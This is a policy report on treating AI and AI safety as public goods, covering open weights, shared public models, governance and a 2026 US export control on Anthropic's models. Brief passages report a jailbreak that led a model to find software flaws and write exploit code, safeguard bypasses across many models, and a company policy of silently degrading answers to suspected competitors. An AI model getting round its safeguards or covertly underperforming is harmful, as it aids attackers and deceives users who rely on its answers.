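Hirshleifer's conclusion seems to contradict the idea that safety is harder to supply than capability. He found that, compared with a public good whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions, people undersupply a weakest-link good less and a best-shot good more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. A person who neglects their stretch of a shared wall gets flooded or invaded too, whereas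 people waiting for a discovery can each hope that somebody else will pay for it.

But that result applies to goods nobody can sell. An AI company can charge for a capable model, and a drug company can patent a cure, so neither has to rely on voluntary contributions. Nobody can charge the world for preventing a disaster. Companies therefore have a much stronger business reason to supply capability than safety.

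Varian's analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to set a legal standard of care and make developers that fall short of it pay for the damage that follows. Under the weakest-link rule, this produces the right amount of care, and it gives each developer a reason to expect care from the others. Making a developer pay for any damage, however careful it has been, does not in general produce the right amount.

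### Safety as the global public good

If the market neglects containment, perhaps governments should treat safety, rather than AI itself, as the global public good. Blomquist and colleagues examined this idea in a 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Protection from a runaway model or an engineered epidemic is a public good in the textbook sense. The developer pays the whole cost of precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to take too few.

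Blomquist and colleagues match policies to Hirshleifer's three rules. Common standards need wide participation, or developers will move to countries with laxer rules. Basic monitoring is needed wherever people build or use AI, just as health agencies must watch for new diseases everywhere. For breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove that a system will behave as intended, governments can concentrate money on a few strong teams and then distribute the results. A single state may even supply such a good because it gains enough to justify the cost. AISI, for example, gives away Inspect, the software it uses to test models.

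They also list reasons why the idea may work badly:

- **Accountability.** If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may feel less of it.
- **Investment.** A company that must share its safety research pays for something its competitors can use, so it may do less of it.
- **Entanglement.** Because research on safety and on capabilities overlaps, companies can pass off the second as the first ("safety-washing").
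- **Equity.** Poorer countries may see safety rules as a brake on their development, imposed by countries that already have AI.
- **Sovereignty.** States dislike international bodies with power over them, and inspectors would need access to things that states want to hide.

Accountability may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone who can build a dangerous model has to contain it, but countries that cannot build one have no such duty. Climate negotiators accepted a similar principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Entanglement is harder to solve, though Blomquist and colleagues think governments could still share incident-reporting procedures, tools for detecting harmful content and shutdown mechanisms without adding much to anyone's capabilities. That would leave out much of the research on controlling very capable systems, which may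 matter most.

### Arguments for publishing the weights

The dispute over open weights became public in July 2026, with reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a ban. He shared an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open models to open-source software. Programmers anywhere can study and improve such software, and it now runs most of the internet and many US military systems.

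Defenders of open software say that openness helps them find flaws before criminals do, and AI seems to be speeding up that work. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux project fixed more than a thousand in one month. But Horne expects attacks to rise, because attackers can also find old weaknesses on a large scale. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake on somebody else's network, whereas a defender's agent could shut down the hospital it protects.

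In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, each side has a cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If that ratio is 1 for the defender and 2 for the attacker, the attacker gives up. A free AI model that halves both ratios doesn't change that. But if it cuts the defender's to 0.5 and the attacker's to 0.4, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to spend as much as it can. Open models therefore have to help defenders at least about as much as they help attackers, and whether they do may differ between a large bank and a small clinic.

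Another argument for open access is that a world with many models is less fragile. If every hospital used the same model, one flaw could affect all of them at once. Variety does reduce that risk, but counting models overstates the variety, because a weakness in one of Alibaba's Qwen models could easily survive in many of the versions derived from it. Distillation may also pass one model's faults to another.

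Closed models are not safe either. Willison quotes the letter's warning that they "can be breached, misused, or fail", and the evidence supports this. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that AISI tested more than 30 leading models and found that users could get round the safeguards of all of them. Access also leaks through the illegal resale that the NCSC described, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked within days in 2023. This weakens the case for relying on closed models, but a company can still cut off a reseller or repair a safeguard later, while the publisher of an open model can do neither.

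### Who should control access

Even if closed models are safer, their owners gain power over everybody else. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of firms now decide who may work on the most capable systems and which research they may do. He cites an Anthropic policy from mid-2026 under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

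He adds that gatekeeping makes AI less safe. "Safety is error correction," he writes, and medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly look for mistakes. Universities, where much of modern AI began, have little access to the best systems. But the comparison with aviation is limited, because engineers can learn from a crash and change the next aircraft, while releasing a better model does not undo the release of a dangerous one.

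Konwinski, who does not call for unconditional openness, proposes a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions the chips and models to work near the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Scientists there could study dangerous models without publishing the weights. Someone would still have to decide who gets access, so the commons would be a club good, but with a much broader membership than an AI company's staff.

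Governments can also control who gets access, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned from the US order of June 2026. The statement on cryptography raises a similar worry, because one government learned about weaknesses in systems used worldwide and helped decide what everyone else would be told. Closed control can also become irreversible. If a firm or state used it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, other people could not take that power back, just as a developer cannot recall published weights.

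### Anthropic's position and its critics

In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although critics had accused it of wanting one. It called harmless open models a public good and argued that banning American businesses from using open models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who mostly operate outside legitimate American businesses. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It disputes the Microsoft letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and it thinks tests should settle both questions.

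In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller accuses Dario Amodei of using fear to get rid of competitors. Like Catalini, Miller thinks safety rules could entrench the biggest companies. He calls the danger regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself, and compares it to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. He argues that the cost of testing would drive out open models, forcing businesses to buy from firms like Anthropic.

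The exemption that Anthropic supports for less capable models answers part of Miller's charge, which is stronger against the tests' consequences than against their cost. If a hosted model fails, its owner can add monitoring, restrict some uses and try again. The developer of an open model has few such remedies, because users can remove most safeguards. The same test would therefore burden open models more than closed ones, which are the kind Anthropic sells. The extra burden may be justified if open models are more dangerous.

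Tests would also have to be worldwide, because a gap in any one country could undermine containment. Anthropic accepts this and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement among governments. It favours extra scrutiny for models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and go well beyond earlier models' abilities. Such a rule could miss the models most likely to be open, so regulators would also have to test models that trail the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a seventeenth of the lower figure. Its abilities also only matched those of earlier models.

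### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

GCSP lists cyberattacks separately from biological and chemical weapons, and there are good reasons to regulate them separately. Companies can repair software in days or weeks, and good security would stop most of the attacks the NCSC has seen. Organisations that neglect their defences also bear much of the damage, which gives them a reason to improve. In cybersecurity, it makes sense to give defenders the strongest models first and allow open release some months later. The delay would have to be long enough for hospitals and small firms, not just large technology companies, to strengthen their defences.

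A new disease would spread even to people who had taken every precaution, and a software update could not protect them. Anthropic worries that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. It cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. This danger is unproven, and making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill that a model cannot supply by itself. But a mistake could kill people in every country, so the case for withholding weights is much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

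The danger need not rule out open models altogether. Developers can leave dangerous biological material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open protein models and removed little other knowledge, but that users might restore the missing knowledge with further training. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, keeping such a tool on a company's servers will protect people only until someone rebuilds it.

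## Who would pay for shared AI and who would run it

Somebody has to pay for a model even if every government agrees that it is safe to share. Anyone who can use it for free has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding.

### Ten countries and one model

Suppose a shared model would cost $10 billion to build and would be worth $3 billion to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $30 billion, yet no country would spend $10 billion on its own to gain $3 billion. If all ten split the cost, each pays $1 billion and ends up $2 billion better off. But a country that stays out while the other nine pay ends up $3 billion better off.

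The model might still get built, because four countries are enough. Each would pay $2.5 billion for a gain of $3 billion. If one of them pulled out, the other three would each have to pay $3.3 billion, more than they would gain, and would give up. In a group of five, any member could leave knowing that the other four would still build the model. The ten countries would therefore argue mostly about which four have to pay.

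Countries could end free riding on a shared model by keeping it on a server and admitting only those that contribute. But the model would then be a club good, and a country too poor to pay would go without, even though admitting it would add nothing to the cost of building the model.

Paul Samuelson also gave a rule for how much to spend on a public good. Spending should rise until the marginal benefits (what one further step is worth to each user), added together, equal the marginal cost of that step:

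MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB₁₀ = MC

Suppose the ten countries can improve their model in steps of $5 billion. The first step is worth $0.8 billion to each country, or $8 billion in all, so they should take it. The second is worth $0.5 billion to each, or exactly $5 billion in all, so they should stop there. A country that counted only its own benefit would pay for neither. In practice nobody knows the benefits, and a government has a reason to understate its own if its share of the bill depends on the benefit it reports.

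### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, deals with free riding by treaty. Its member states pay according to their national income, and everyone can read the results. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for a similar European laboratory because no single European country can afford the investment needed to compete in large AI models. It proposes that the laboratory work mainly on making AI trustworthy, with a budget of €35 billion over three years. Per year, that is roughly eight times what CERN costs.

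Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has used the CERN comparison since 2024. *EU to invest €50B to 'supercharge' innovation in artificial intelligence* (Science|Business, 2025) reports that she announced €50 billion of investment, on top of €150 billion that companies had pledged. Much of the effort has gone into hardware. AIwire (2025) counted 13 "AI Factories", regional centres that give start-ups, public bodies and researchers access to computing power. The Commission also planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, von der Leyen said there would be seven of them, for about €30 billion.

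Europe has offered less support for the model itself. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan for an open model of more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. FCT, Portugal's science foundation, describes the prize as up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for one year. An opinion article, Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, argues that such initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs, which is a fair criticism when they are compared with the €35 billion proposal.

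### What nine governments already run

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compared the programmes of nine governments and found four approaches. In outsourced provision, the government gets computing power and models from companies. In networked collaboration, it funds universities and non-profit institutes, which make most of the technical decisions. In state-corporate fusion, it steers companies through investment funds and ownership. In a public option, it pays for and runs a service alongside private ones. Most governments mix these approaches, so the table gives one prominent project for each. The classifications of Britain, the EU and Singapore are this report's own, based on Sitaraman and Parek's definitions.

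| Government | Approach | Project | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Outsourced provision | Computing and models donated by companies | American researchers |
| **India** | Outsourced provision | 18,000 chips in private hands, at a discount | Indian researchers and firms |
| **Canada** | Networked collaboration | AI research institutes | Canadian researchers, firms and agencies |
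| **Britain** | Networked collaboration | University supercomputers | British researchers |
| **European Union** | Networked collaboration | AI Factories | European start-ups and researchers |
| **China** | State-corporate fusion | State stakes in AI firms | Whoever the firms choose |
| **United Arab Emirates** | Public option | Falcon models | Anyone |
| **Japan** | Public option | ABCI supercomputer | Researchers and firms in Japan |
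| **Singapore** | Public option | SEA-LION language models | Anyone |

Projects that supply computing power mostly serve a country's own people. Computing power is the easiest part of AI to fund and the least useful to other countries, because a government can pay for it and keep the benefit at home. Projects that build AI models are open to foreigners but tend to be small.

Even public computing programmes are fragile. Britain put £500 million into the first stage of its research supercomputers, then cut funding after the 2024 election. India takes capacity first from the lowest bidders, which has led to complaints that it gets chips near the end of their useful lives. Sitaraman and Parek consider outsourcing the fastest approach, but they warn that it makes governments more dependent on a few companies and less able to judge what they are buying. A public option builds that expertise but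 needs steady funding for years.

### Pooling by middle powers

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint company for countries such as Canada, Japan, Spain and Switzerland. Each country would nominate a national laboratory or company. The joint company would handle pretraining, the expensive first stage that produces the base models, and each country would then adapt a copy to its own languages and run it in its own data centres. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan think the laboratories could move up to 70 per cent of their pretraining money to other work, because they would no longer be repeating one another's training runs.

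The Airbus comparison does not hold for payment, because airlines had to buy the aircraft, while Taylor and Tan want to give the base models away. Countries outside the group could therefore use the models without contributing. Members would get benefits that outsiders would not, such as trained engineers and a say over which languages the models learn, and these would have to be worth the membership fee.

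Tan and colleagues suggest starting with four laboratories. They estimate that ten people with about $150,000 of computing time could build a first service from existing open models in three months. That would test whether people want it, but building their own leading model would cost about $2 billion. They also warn against permanent national quotas for contributions, citing projects damaged by politics, and want a plan for closing the company down if it fails. Computing power is another constraint, because the United States and China hold most of it. Everyone else has a fifth of the world's AI compute by Kahl's figures, and a tenth by those of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

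### Switzerland's model and the cost of using it

Switzerland has gone furthest in treating a language model as a public good. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* describes the initial investment in the wider programme behind the model as more than 10 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), plus 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities. At the price *Airbus for AI* uses, about $1.50 an hour, those 10 million hours would cost $15 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in four hours.

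*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads and found real uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks held it back. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was getting about six million downloads a month in May 2025. The Swiss team released a better version, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026, and the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) says regular updates will follow.

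Most people cannot run a model of this size themselves, so a non-profit service, the Public AI Inference Utility, runs it for them on machines lent by cloud companies and public computing centres. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) put the initial allocation at more than 115,000 GPU-hours, worth about $170,000 at the same price. Every answer uses machine time, so a free service costs more to run as more people use it.

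In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue from this that open models need public money to last. Downloaded weights are of little use without chips, further training and a usable product. Private companies trained the strongest open models, and they can stop releasing new ones or tighten the licences. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for running and improving models as well as for their initial training. They compare an open model to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers need a paid guide.

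The case for public funding is stronger for training open models than for running them. Many companies already compete to run the same open models cheaply, and a government could pay them to serve schools or poor households without owning any machines. No similar competition ensures that anyone will train next year's open model. Tan and colleagues themselves point out that Meta and other companies would gain if taxpayers made open models cheaper to run.

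### How far public money would go

According to Fortune's October 2026 figures, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. The proposed CERN for AI would spend about €12 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of that total.

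A laboratory with that budget could not lead but could probably follow, as Moonshot did when it nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on perhaps an eleventh of the compute. A European laboratory would have about a third of what Anthropic now spends on compute, so it seems able to build a model less than a year behind the best. But it would have to recruit good researchers in a market where Meta was reportedly offering some of them $100 million. It might also have to do without distillation, since public laboratories tend to be cautious about legal risks.

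Serving the whole world would be harder. Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate that answering ChatGPT's queries costs $5 billion a year, which comes to about $5.50 for each of its 900 million users. At that rate, a free service for the two to three billion new users Graylin has in mind would cost $11 billion to $17 billion a year, about as much as the CERN for AI's entire budget.

Some advocates think public AI should reduce dependence on commercial systems and meet needs that companies neglect, rather than compete with those systems. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, takes this view. It favours open data sets for poorly served languages and small models for public services, which governments could probably afford with the money they already spend. But it also calls for permanently open models as close to the frontier as possible, which would need a budget more like that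 of the CERN for AI.

### Why companies give models away

The cheapest policy is to let companies such as Alibaba and Meta keep paying for shared AI. In April 2026, Jamison and Yu studied why such firms do so, using 95 open models from five companies. In their account, a company that releases a model learns from the developers who adapt it and builds a better successor. They found that having 100 more developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average open model scored about 0.25. Alibaba was the only major model owner with a measurable short-term gain.

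They also found that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models improve, and they estimate that releasing more of a model attracts no more developers once it scores above about 0.43. The best models are expensive for others to run, and their owners can earn more by selling access. Countries that rely on free models may therefore depend on companies that have not yet caught up.

The explanation based on future gains is less certain than the result about quality. Jamison and Yu assumed a short-term gain of 2.5 per developer to calculate what openness costs a company. When they used that cost to estimate the gain, they got 0.03, about an eightieth of what they had assumed. They report that repeating the procedure until the assumed and estimated gains agreed was numerically unstable.

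### The reward for inventing

If anyone may use an invention for free, its inventor may not earn back the cost of developing it. In the growth theory of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, firms pay for research because a successful invention earns monopoly profits until somebody invents something better. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $250 million a month while nothing matches it. A four-month lead would just cover the cost, and a six-month lead would leave a profit of $500 million. If a law made the company publish the weights on the first day, the company would lose most of the $1 billion, so it would probably not build the model.

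Goldstein and Salib draw on later work by Aghion and Howitt, which found that innovation is highest when firms face enough competition to push them but can still profit. They think AI may already be close to that point, with about four companies at the frontier and cheaper models following some months later. They also use this finding to argue against regulating AI companies as public utilities, an option Narechania and Sitaraman would like governments to consider. A regulator can set a fair price for water because water does not change, but even experts disagree about which AI research will work. Goldstein and Salib therefore want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. Utility rules might also leave out most of the world, because they would protect only customers within the regulator's reach.

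The objection is a strong reason not to force companies to publish their best models, but it is weak against a public model that trails the frontier. Leading companies already compete with free models a few months behind their own, and a public model released even later would take little from their profits. Goldstein and Salib doubt public laboratories for a different reason, which is that the state would compete with companies for scarce engineers and chips and so crowd out private investment. They would support a state laboratory with a goal the market is unlikely to pursue.

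Defenders of public science reply that a government can pay for research in advance, so nobody needs a monopoly to recover the cost. The internet and GPS began with government funding, CERN gave the World Wide Web away in 1993, and the Human Genome Project published its results. In 2021 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had sought public funding before turning to investors, but "there was no interest". But Google invented the transformer, and companies built all the leading language models of recent years. Governments have also lost interest in AI several times, which contributed to the "AI winters" of the last century.

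A government can also buy an invention after somebody has made it. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son pensions in return for their photographic process, then published it. If a year-old model still earned $20 million a month and had two years of useful life left, $480 million would compensate its owner for publishing the weights. Ten countries could split that for $48 million each. Each would still be tempted to let the others pay, but the bill would be much smaller, and the company would keep what it had earned by being first.

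### Votes, vetoes and refusals

Countries that share a model have to share decisions about it. At CERN each member state has one vote, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. At the International Monetary Fund votes depend largely on how much each country contributes, and the United States has about a sixth of them. Major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so it can block them alone. A large contributor to an AI laboratory would probably prefer the IMF's system, and a small one CERN's. In the ten-country example, each of the four payers has a veto whatever the treaty's voting rules, because the project ends if any of them leaves. The six countries that pay nothing have no such veto, although they use the model too.

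The hardest decisions may be about which requests the model should refuse. Suppose each of the ten governments objects to a different 2 per cent of requests, some to political satire and others to advice on abortion. The model would refuse 20 per cent of requests if any one government could insist on a refusal, and none if all ten had to agree. Under the second rule, each government would be paying for a model that answers requests it thinks should be refused.

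*Airbus for AI* proposes sharing only the base model and letting each country adapt it, which would avoid much of this conflict. Each country could set its own rules on satire, but not on help with making a virus, because an epidemic could spread to other countries. Members could agree on a short list of requests that every version of the model must refuse and leave the rest to each country. A global body, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025, would have to negotiate that list among governments that trust one another less than the members of a smaller group would.

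Such a list would bind only people who use the model through a service that members control. If members published the weights, anyone could train the refusals away, and the only lasting decision would be what to leave out of the training data. A few engineers would make that decision before any outsider had seen the model. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site, its developers publish their alignment principles, the rules they train the model to follow. Outsiders can therefore criticise the rules but not vote on them. The developers also do not control every service built on the model. Petersen notes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL does not run that chatbot or manage its users' data.

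A shared laboratory would also depend on chips, most of which American companies design. The United States could therefore delay the project with export controls without joining it or paying anything.

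## How the United States and China have acted

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published plans for AI three days apart. The Americans aimed for global dominance, and the Chinese wrote that AI could be an international public good. Since then the American government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Chinese officials have discussed keeping their country's best models from foreigners.

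### American policy before June 2026

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Much of the plan is about getting other countries to use American AI. It proposes exporting complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American alliance. It also encourages American companies to release open models, which businesses and universities around the world might adopt as standards.

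The export packages fit the idea of AI as a national asset because the government decides who may buy them, but open models do not, since anyone can download them. The administration could want both because it hoped the rest of the world would build on American technology, and a free model may serve that goal as well as an expensive one.

The Trump administration was less willing to share control. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to use AI to check that countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons. So the administration would cooperate against a specific danger but opposed the kind of international authority that Bengio's plan requires.

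The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written after the two presidents met in May 2026, notes that the United States had also freed trade in mid-range chips and equipment. The United States kept strict controls on the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. Selling the H200 makes sense if the aim is to keep China dependent on Nvidia, and wariness of that dependence may be why China has been reluctant to buy it.

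### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a scheme in which AI companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government review before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used compulsion instead, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations that look for software weaknesses to repair. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'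 nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night but kept its older models available.

In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) called the block the first export control to target specific AI models. The Biden administration had written general controls on model exports, but the Trump administration does not enforce them, as export-control specialist Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk.

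The letter gave no details of the danger. According to the best-documented explanation, researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents it computers, reported a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). It led Fable 5 to point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

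Other explanations circulated. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without the White House's permission. The Reuters report *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes American worries that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services could misuse American AI. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its defences. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans as well, and used export law because they knew it would force Anthropic to shut the model down completely.

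A nationality rule makes sense if the worry was foreign spies, but it does little against a jailbreak, which an American criminal can use too. Transformer's explanation therefore fits the Amazon report better.

Some critics suspected that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. After the order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated having removed Anthropic from the Pentagon. The dispute may well have made officials less patient, but a grudge against Anthropic does not explain why the government also asked OpenAI later that month to limit the release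 of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Kimi is an open Chinese model, so if the tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from China. But the tests cover only the jailbreak that Amazon found, and a better one might have exposed the stronger hacking skills that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

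Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also stopped more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for research. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had been testing the earlier Mythos Preview for vulnerabilities, so the delay partly affected people who were trying to defend allied countries' networks.

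### MacCarthy's charge of licensing

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that the United States now has a "de-facto licensing regime" for AI models. Officials decide whether a model is available to everybody, to nobody or only to approved customers. Within three weeks, the government kept Fable 5 off the market and then let it return, and restricted Mythos 5 to organisations it had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after the government's request. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

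Fortune (2026) calls the whole arrangement "essentially a licensing regime". For Anthropic, that is almost literally correct. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably sent the company what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. The description fits OpenAI less closely, because it received a request.

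Under ordinary licensing, a drug maker knows which trials it has to run and can appeal if a regulator turns it down. Anthropic, by contrast, did not know what standard it had failed or, at first, what would satisfy the government.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Export law covers technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreigner inside it, but a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users abroad receive only its answers. Rozenshtein says that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it. The government could argue that some answers are controlled technology because they help people build cyber weapons. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the company's filters could not block them.

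MacCarthy is therefore right about the effect. But the system depends on companies choosing to comply, and Anthropic had reasons not to fight. It wanted its models back quickly, had filed to sell shares to the public, and agreed with part of the principle. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company should expect a government to believe it if it keeps describing its product as a munition.

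### Why the order reached Americans too

Access to a hosted model is excludable, but a company can exclude a group only if it knows who belongs to it. After the June order, Anthropic needed only hours to shut out all users, but it could not shut out foreigners alone because few online services record their users' nationality. Anthropic could ask for passports in future, as banks do, but some people would still get round the checks. MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers already reach American models through proxies in other countries, although the American companies officially refuse users in China.

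A government can deny a hosted model to everyone or reserve it for a few hundred institutions, but it can't easily make it available to all of its own citizens and nobody else. Approving a short list of organisations is much easier, and that is how Mythos 5 became available again.

The ban also caused trouble inside the company. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreigners shuts most engineers out of their own models. This exaggerates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens and the usual rule for employees exempts permanent residents. But Rozenshtein observes that even a narrower ban might have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

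### Allies and customers

The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" and began to study their effect on European users, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians who called for Europe to have its own AI, from Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, to Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not understand why a government that favoured selling advanced chips to China would ban the British from using America's best models.

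Ball had a point, because controls on chips hold a rival back more than controls on models do. The administration had a separate reason for each decision. It wanted to sell chips, and it feared that the model could immediately be used for hacking. But its allies saw only the two decisions together.

Competitors saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that companies in any country could download and run. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising, but work on the models must have begun earlier.

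They also point to the growing use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The June order cannot have caused much of this growth, because most of it must have come earlier. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in the quarter that began on the day Fable 5 returned, so any loss of trust did not quickly lead to a loss of business. Governments take longer to change suppliers, and the order may have more effect on what they build over the next few years.

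Many other countries already use both American and Chinese technology. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on China's Qwen models, and the Emirates also buy American chips, on which Washington has relaxed its limits. Brazil belongs to China's new AI organisation and remains a large market for American software. American companies also use Chinese models, and MacCarthy's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming tool Cursor. A second supplier protects such buyers if the first cuts them off, and they lose that protection if either government persuades them to use only its own side's AI.

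### China's "international public good"

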